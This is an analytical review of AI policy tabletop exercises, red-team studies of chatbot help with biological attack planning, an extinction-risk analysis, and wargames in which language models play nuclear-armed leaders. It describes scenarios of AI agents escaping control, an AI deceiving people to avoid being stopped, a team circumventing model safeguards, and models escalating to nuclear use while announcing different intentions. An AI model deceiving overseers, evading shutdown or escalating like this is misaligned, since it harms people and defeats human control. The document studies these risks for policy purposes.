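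Here players had to decide whether to believe others' claims about AI. China's timetable implied that AGI was a year away, and the company said AGI had already arrived. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

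Players were more deeply split over what it would mean to build AGI first. Those who thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who cared more about safety would give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

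More intelligence could in principle settle the main dispute in Robot Insurgency, because there is a fact about who carried out the attack. It would help less in Two Moonshots, where a spy might discover how many chips China has bought but not whether a six-month lead in AGI would be permanent. The players' answers also depended on how they defined AGI, because a definition that AI could meet next month leaves less time to act than one that AI may not meet for years. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted a capability to assess first-mover advantage quickly. Probably nobody could build one, because the advantage would come from a technology that nobody has yet used.

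*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten Viral Uplift exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a global pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI only makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes their nature, and about whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The first question affects the second. If AI gives trained biologists a modest boost, it makes sense to watch the biologists. But if it lets amateurs make a pandemic virus, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks better. Players also disagreed about deterrence and how much scientific and commercial progress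 to sacrifice for security.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whatever the answers to these questions, because it would detect a virus whether AI, a laboratory accident or nature had produced it. In Robot Insurgency, participants also widely supported backups and defences that would help against any attacker. Participants in these exercises seem to agree most readily on measures that let them put off the argument about AI.

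*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) shifts the focus from security to the economy. It draws on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games covered two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers quickly enough to overwhelm existing safety nets.

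A related study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), combined observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and earlier literature to examine what people outside government could do. Its suggestions include having insurers and large customers demand evidence of safety, and having employers and unions plan for workers to change jobs. The findings draw on all three kinds of evidence together, so it is hard to tell what the exercises contributed.

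### Cabinets in Europe

RAND has also used this method abroad. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

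In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. Ministers can put pressure on the company in the first turn, but they lose that leverage in the second, when an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safeguards.

Officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so they recommended agreeing on thresholds beforehand. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset, a dilemma that did not arise in the American scenario about rogue agents. The players found that specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence.

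All of these seats went to senior officials, unlike most of those in Robot Insurgency. The exercise also dealt with a more ordinary danger, criminals misusing a commercial product, which doesn't require AGI. Its recommendations could therefore be useful even if AI progress stopped.

### How many sessions there have been

In October 2025 Girven, a RAND researcher who helps to run the exercises, counted 52 sessions over the previous year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is an average of 13 to 14 players. By the summer of 2026, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* put the total number of sessions at "hundreds".

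The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the two economic scenarios together cover 46 sessions. Even allowing for the European exercises and other scenarios, such as Cyber Surprise, the detailed findings seem to come from a minority of all the sessions.

Smith and colleagues and Girven both promised a comparison across scenarios. Sytsma's November 2026 report provides only part of it, because both of its scenarios concern the economy and society. A wider comparison could show which preparations players request in every kind of crisis. Rapid technical analysis of AI systems may be one, because players wanted it after a cyberattack, after a company's claim to have built AGI, and in the European cabinets. However, RAND wrote or helped to write all three scenarios, and each centred on technical uncertainty.

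### What a given premise can reveal

RAND argues for using games because AGI is still hypothetical and people disagree about what it is, so there are no data from which to estimate its effects. A game can still show how the parts of a problem are connected. For example, a decision about Taiwan might depend on who wrote a piece of computer code. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

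This is a sound use of the method, but it limits what anyone can conclude. Players in Robot Insurgency never considered how likely AI agents are to escape and take over factories, because the briefing told them it had happened. The exercise would have produced much the same list of wishes whether the real chance of the crisis was one in ten or one in a million. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how it might happen.

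A government with a limited budget needs an estimate of how likely a crisis is. If backup systems cost $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, that crisis alone would justify buying them as long as it had more than a 1% chance of happening during the systems' lifetime. An exercise can suggest backups as an option and may roughly indicate how much they would help, but the probability to compare with that 1% has to be estimated some other way. Cheap measures, such as a private channel to Beijing, are worth having even if the crisis is very unlikely. So are measures that would justify their cost in other emergencies, which is another reason to take seriously the players' preference for backups and disease surveillance.

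The premise also influences which needs come up. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked players how to respond to that uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that players considered attribution essential. The more informative finding is that attribution mattered because the best response to one suspect would ruin the response to another. Likewise, the European organisers had the state fund FlowGPT's developer, and officials then found it difficult to act against a company the state had funded.

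RAND plans a better test in future runs of Robot Insurgency, in which some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones could show whether either capability makes a difference. If players who know the culprit still can't agree on what to do, attribution was not the main obstacle, and money for improving it should go elsewhere. A fair comparison would need similar groups of players and an otherwise unchanged scenario, but the first four groups were not similar, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between their runs.

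Girven goes further and describes the sessions as "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI, and as a source of evidence on how the quality of decisions changes when technology speeds up. The first claim is fair if "empirical base" means a large collection of notes on what informed people said. The second would require a standard for a good decision and sessions that differ only in the speed of the technology, and the reports on Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots describe neither.

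Outsiders can also mistake an exercise's premise for a finding. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI companies have started to rehearse their own "day after" catastrophes. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, a critique of that story, argues that journalists treat such scenarios as evidence that the threat is real, and treat serious people's worry as a reason to worry. In Lawson's view, the cybersecurity debate has followed the same pattern for thirty years.

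Lawson was writing about the companies' rehearsals, but RAND's publicity carries some of the same risk. Sytsma's report opens with the message that disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". Players reached that view in scenarios RAND designed to model profound economic disruption. Readers can reasonably conclude that current tools would fail in those scenarios, but a hurried reader could easily take the opening message as a forecast.

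### Who pays, and who uses the results

RAND started the American exercise on rogue agents independently, without a commission from any government department, and paid for it from its operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues list eight donors: Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. RAND states that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Sytsma writes that RAND funded the economic games from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts and money from its investment fund, and names no individual donors.

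Several of the listed donors, including Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI for years. RAND's statement covers what its researchers find and recommend, but not the earlier choice of which questions deserve a research centre and hundreds of exercises. Donors can affect that choice by funding one subject and not another. The findings show no sign that anyone biased them. For instance, players in Two Moonshots often favoured helping AI companies to move faster, which a donor worried about AI would be unlikely to want.

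Independence from government also has a practical drawback. No office had asked for the results of Robot Insurgency or had to respond to them, whereas in 1995 RAND was working for a Pentagon board that needed answers. The exercise's clearest route to influence is through the current officials who played, who may remember in a real crisis that nobody knew how to switch the robots off. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted, but name no agency that has begun to build or write any of them. Harrigan's proposed amendment to the next defence act would require the Pentagon's AI office to run such exercises and turn them into plans.

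## Red teams that tested whether AI could cause mass harm

Players in RAND's Viral Uplift exercises had to accept that AI had helped to create a dangerous virus. Other RAND researchers have tested premises of this kind. One group had people play terrorists, some with chatbots and some without, and compared the attacks they planned. Another group doubted that AI could wipe out humanity and tried to disprove its own view.

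### Planning an attack with the chatbots of 2023

In the summer of 2023, Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could give attackers useful help that they would not find on the internet (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). They wrote four scenarios, about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams of three researchers worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models. The organisers assigned the teams at random.

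Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a detailed attack plan. The 45 players, including those on three extra teams, came from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. None used classified information. RAND paid for the study from gifts and operating income, and AI companies gave it secure access to the models.

Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology would work and four whether the operation would. They met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and scored it again. A plan's overall "viability" was the geometric mean of its two scores:

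Viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scored 5 for one half and 1 for the other got 2.2 overall, less than a plan that scored 3 for both. This makes sense because an attack fails if either half fails.

| Teams | Number of teams | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with a model but little knowledge of biology or AI | 2 | 1.69 |
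| Extra team skilled at getting round a model's safeguards | 1 | 5.24 |

Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower than those without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The judges did not consider any plan satisfactory.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. The extra team, made up of people who break AI safeguards, scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues put this down to its careful reading of scientific papers. Its score was also generous, because only four experts judged its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best main team, which scored 5.11.

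Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. One team using model B said it had been getting the information it needed but then received the lowest score of the 12 main teams, so users' impressions were a poor guide to whether a model had helped them.

### How much the null result ruled out

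Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the capabilities of the models of the time, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the models might have made plans substantially worse or somewhat better.

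An improvement of 0.8 would have taken the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still a plan with multiple flaws. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a 2023 chatbot did not turn an ordinary group into competent attackers. It is much weaker evidence about unusual groups. If a model enabled one group in a hundred to write a workable plan, the average would barely move, and a sample of 12 teams would probably not include such a group. Unusual groups are the main concern, since only 36 of the nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years used a biological weapon.

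The task may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. When every team produces a poor plan, a tool that helps with some steps may not change the final score. And the teams only wrote plans, so the experiment could not show whether a model would help someone carry one out. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

RAND's conclusion matched official opinion. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provided only what was already on the internet. This agreement does not show that the commission relied on RAND's study.

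### The case against reassurance

Both conclusions are now out of date because they concerned models that are several generations old. A year later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit, found that large-scale risks from models in the near future were increasingly hard to rule out. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model then outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

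In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND itself, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the danger had already arrived. They dispute the assumption, made in many safety assessments, that a novice with good instructions would still fail for lack of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words, such as a feel for when cells look healthy. Brent and McKelvey reply that a Norwegian ultranationalist without formal training made explosives through complex chemistry in 2011, and that much laboratory work can be described in text. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that these gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus in the laboratory.

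Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and nobody followed the instructions at a bench. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed, or whether an amateur could do as well in biology. Mouton and colleagues asked whether models were more useful than the internet, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models' guidance was accurate. A model could give accurate guidance and still be no more useful than the internet if the same guidance were already online. RAND published both studies, in effect a Team A and a Team B, but had no jury to make them answer the same question.

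Brent and McKelvey also object that assessments overlook how AI can help people who already have skills. In their June 2025 preprint, they call for better tests but concede that it might be too late for such tests to make much difference.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Resolving the dispute over tacit knowledge required an experiment in which people did the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, with 153 participants who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous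 requests. The experiment tested the practical stage that the RAND study had left out, though it was not a red team because nobody played an attacker.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The organisers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

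These figures determine how much a null result should change anyone's mind. Suppose an official thought it equally likely that models double the odds of success or have no effect. A trial like this one would find nothing 64% of the time if they double the odds, and about 95% of the time if they have no effect. After a null result, the official should put the probability of a doubling at:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

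This is only a little below the original 50%. If the official had been worried about a tripling instead, the same calculation would give 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95), or about 22%. The null result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Active Site, which ran the trial, draws a similar conclusion in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, claiming only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

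Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. Of 22 intermediate steps, people with models reached 21 more often than the others did, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

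Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) focuses on one task that began with a choice of materials and method, which a model should have been able to help with. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with models had chosen the right materials and only 12 had finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

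People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This weakens the case that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak likewise warn biosecurity officials against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience.

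### The newest tests and stronger safeguards

Models help novices much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where the two were compared. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so an attacker who delegates more of the work to AI may get more out of it than these participants did.

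RAND has begun to test that possibility. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, gave seven AI agents specialised biological software and found that the agents could select programs and take the first steps in using them. Those steps are well short of designing anything dangerous, and the team recommends testing design ability next. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many older test questions no longer provide new information about the models. Recent progress was mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real attacks.

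None of these results translates directly into a probability of attack, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* includes one attempt to convert them. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain, such as the police and a lack of motive or money.

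AI companies have strengthened their safeguards. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* notes that Anthropic activated stricter protections (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because of concerns about biological risks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that the company blocked, and points out that it acted voluntarily. The users in these cases were scientists, and trials with novices can't measure how much a model would help people like them.

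Safeguards also complicate comparisons over time. The RAND teams of 2023 used models that could refuse to answer, so their result reflected both the models' capabilities and their refusals. Hong and colleagues removed the filters, which gives a better idea of what an attacker could get from a stolen model, or from a downloadable one without safeguards. A government needs frequent tests of both kinds. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February. A co-author complained in METR's article that in-depth studies often do not fit companies' release schedules.

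### Trying to refute a reassuring hypothesis

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led an engineer and a mathematician in testing a much broader claim. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They believed people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. They then played devil's advocate against their own view by looking for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

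*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examined three pathways to extinction. The team asked only whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would want to. They took extinction literally. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

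| Pathway | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even the world's whole arsenal would probably leave survivors | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pandemics | Some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after society had collapsed | The team could not tell how likely this was, or rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to organise production on a huge scale without other people noticing and stopping it | A real extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

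The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes these verdicts at length. RAND's team analysed scenarios on paper, with no opposing players, so the exercise was not a wargame as the title suggests.

The team concluded that in every pathway an AI would have to aim at extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could create such an AI, perhaps by accident. These four requirements are probably the study's most useful product, because a government can watch for progress on each one, as it would watch the signposts in a set of scenarios.

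### What a failed refutation proves

The hypothesis covers every possible scenario, so a single convincing one would refute it, but finding some scenarios unconvincing cannot prove it. Vermeer's team examined three. A highly capable AI might find a fourth they had not thought of, but that objection applies to any reassurance about a superior opponent and does not show that a fourth scenario exists.

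The team also came closer to refuting its hypothesis than a headline about humanity's resilience would suggest. The report calls the greenhouse gas scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team did not reject the hypothesis, mainly because it could not establish what AI would contribute and because the word "conclusively" sets such a high standard. Defence planners do not usually dismiss an enemy's plan just because nobody can prove that it would work.

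A more serious problem is that the team assumed people would still be able to notice an AI's actions and resist them. An AI that had already taken control of governments and industry would have less to hide and could take as long as it liked. It might even cause extinction without aiming to, as people have done to many species by taking over their habitats. The team argued that nobody could heat the planet to this extent unintentionally, because it would require concealment, but that argument fails if nobody can intervene. The study is therefore more informative about a sudden attack on a functioning society than about what might follow a loss of control.

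Vermeer argues against halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. This is a judgement about values and odds, and the study didn't estimate the probability of extinction or the size of the benefits, so someone could accept all of the team's findings and still favour a halt. Vermeer's other recommendations are easier to defend, because fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research would all be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. No public record links this study or the 2023 red-team exercise to a particular government decision.

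## Wargames on military AI and exercises on AI cyber incidents

The people who played terrorists for RAND in 2023 planned their attacks without an opponent trying to stop them. Wargames add an opponent, which matters for military AI because much of the danger comes from how one side interprets what the other side's machines are doing.

### One game in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, draws on a single wargame. The game is set in a future in which China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the team wanted to know whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed if armed forces make decisions at that speed.

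The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan has published a move-by-move summary. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supports Chinese commanders, but the carrier is so old-fashioned that losing the connection makes little difference. American and Japanese ships then hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China just watches. Next, China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point, and the blockade fails.

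China turns to unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies start hunting its submarines, it shoots down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fires missiles at the allied fleets and declares victory after they withdraw out of range. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she recalls that it was "a different game" once people had died.

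In the game, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but had crews on its ships and submarines, while the allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger. Wong and colleagues considered the allied arrangement less likely to cause escalation, because people can intervene before a strike and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate. However, this arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves.

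RAND lists as one of its main findings that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves better supports two other explanations, that the Americans could not tell the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions and that China could attack unmanned targets without killing anyone. The side that kept people in charge deliberately took the first lethal step.

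Because the team ran only one game, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of escalation runs from 2.5% to 100%. The team also ran no matching game without autonomous weapons, so the players might have escalated even without them. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios.

Later wargames included the missing comparison. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers varied what each group knew about a rival's use of AI. If groups in such a trial behave differently, the information they received is a likely cause. Narrower questions also help. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*,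 Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) examined how AI-enabled vehicles would perform in small battles, and they could do this by adapting the rules and combat statistics of a commercial wargame.

### From exercise to playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, held a tabletop exercise on AI cybersecurity in June 2024. It brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for four hours, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA and Industry Partners Conduct AI Cybersecurity Drill* (2024). Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense among the participants.

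Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the simulated event as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants worked on how to share information while responding to it. This is difficult with AI because the evidence may be spread across organisations. For example, if a bank's AI assistant starts leaking customers' records, the bank can examine its own network, but it may need the developer's help to find out whether someone tampered with the model.

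CISA held a second exercise later that year and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance on how companies that provide, develop or adopt AI can voluntarily share information with the agency and its partners. Virginia Fusion Center's *CISA Launches Playbook To Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reports that the playbook was based on the results of the two exercises and feedback from participants.

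Few exercises on AI have led to such a traceable product. CISA organised the exercises and was also going to write the playbook, whereas players in RAND's AGI exercises asked for playbooks that no agency had agreed to write. But CISA was already planning the playbook before the first exercise, so the exercises contributed to some of its contents but did not prompt CISA to write it. CISA had intended to release the playbook and then test it in the second exercise, but the exercise took place before the release, so CISA could have tested a draft at most. The number of incidents that companies have reported under the playbook, and how quickly they reported them, would be better evidence of its value.

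### 214 experts and their simulated doubles

Stanford researchers combined a larger human wargame with a test of AI players. The background brief by Stanford's Hoover Institution (2023) describes mounting tension over Taiwan in spring 2026, including an unusually large Chinese bomber flight and an American promise to provide the island with missiles. In the game, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. Teams advise the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon.

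*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 214 participants in 48 teams, with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government. The Bellevue Foundation supported the wargaming, and Stanford centres and Open Philanthropy funded members of the research team. Before the first move, the researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon was more or less accurate and that its crew was well or poorly trained. By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers also randomly assigned whether China then seeks to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

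China's behaviour affected what the experts did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. This lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that experts ignore such details, because the study was too small to reliably detect anything but large changes. With about 24 teams in each half of a comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change if the share of teams choosing an action rose from 50% under one condition to about 86% under the other.

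Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models play the same game, 80 times in each configuration. In each game, one model simulated a team of six, including its discussion. The game had 21 possible actions over its two moves.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Chance of aggression in the second move after restraint in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
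| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on the most actions, but this count weights all actions equally. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. It became even more likely to do so when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation of the crisis.

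The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the researchers told them to argue. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. Organisers repeat a human game partly to see how different people handle the same crisis, and much of that benefit is lost if a model's decisions don't vary with the players' described characters.

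### More games or more copies of one player

Human wargames are expensive, so most organisers run only a few. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* proposes using AI to make games shorter and cheaper, so that designers can run many and collect more data. A more extreme version of the idea would replace the players with language models and run thousands of games.

More runs reduce random error but not bias. Suppose experts would order a blockade in 30% of games and a model does so in 50%. After 1,000 simulated games, the estimate would be 50%, give or take three percentage points. With only 24 human games it would be about 30%, give or take 18 points. The usual measure of total error combines both problems:

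Expected squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the rate at which the players choose the action and n is the number of games. The model's expected squared error is 0.20² + 0.25/1,000, or about 0.040. The experts' expected squared error is 0.21/24, or about 0.009. In this example, the simulated games would be more accurate only if the model's bias were below about nine percentage points. Measuring that bias requires human games.

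League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare the problem to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and favour using AI players, but want researchers to calibrate them first. They point out that human games are also biased. For example, players tend to act because they came to play, whereas a real government might wait. The calculation above assumes that the experts are perfect stand-ins for officials, which makes human games look more accurate than they are.

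Bias does less harm if researchers only want to know the effect of changing one detail. A model might order too many blockades in every version of a game and still correctly show that a hostile China leads to more of them. Lamparth and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced the experts' pattern for all three details, and GPT-3.5 did so for two. But two of the three details had no detectable effect on the experts, so a model could match those results by ignoring the details, as it ignored the players' personalities.

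Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models resemble people on average but behave more predictably as they become more capable. If this holds, more capable models might produce even less of the variety that repeated games are meant to reveal. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several contests. The models' strategies were plausible, but people won more because they were better at anticipating how others would play.

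### Newer models in nuclear crises

Three studies published in 2026 put language models in charge of nuclear-armed states, or had the models advise them, and reached very different results.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | League and Dawson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 21 games between models over many turns | 151 scenarios, each a single multiple-choice question | Three versions of one border crisis, with a few runs each |
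| Moves | A menu of 30 options | Two to five options | Free-form |
| Nuclear use | Each model crossed the threshold for tactical use in 64% to 86% of its games | Under 2% of answers on escalation for every model | None until one side received an explicit goal |

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. Random accidents also escalated some moves further and caused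 both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and the company Scale AI instead asked eight models for advice. They put each question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and recommended using it much less often. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time.

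Part of the gap between the first two studies arises because models in Payne's games had many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at some point in 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' designs, since both tested GPT-5.2. Models in Payne's games were trying to win a contest, which creates pressures that a multiple-choice question does not.

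League and Dawson's small test suggests the same. Their AI players found peaceful ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Because the moves were also free-form, League and Dawson cannot say whether the goal or the format explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs that vary the two separately.

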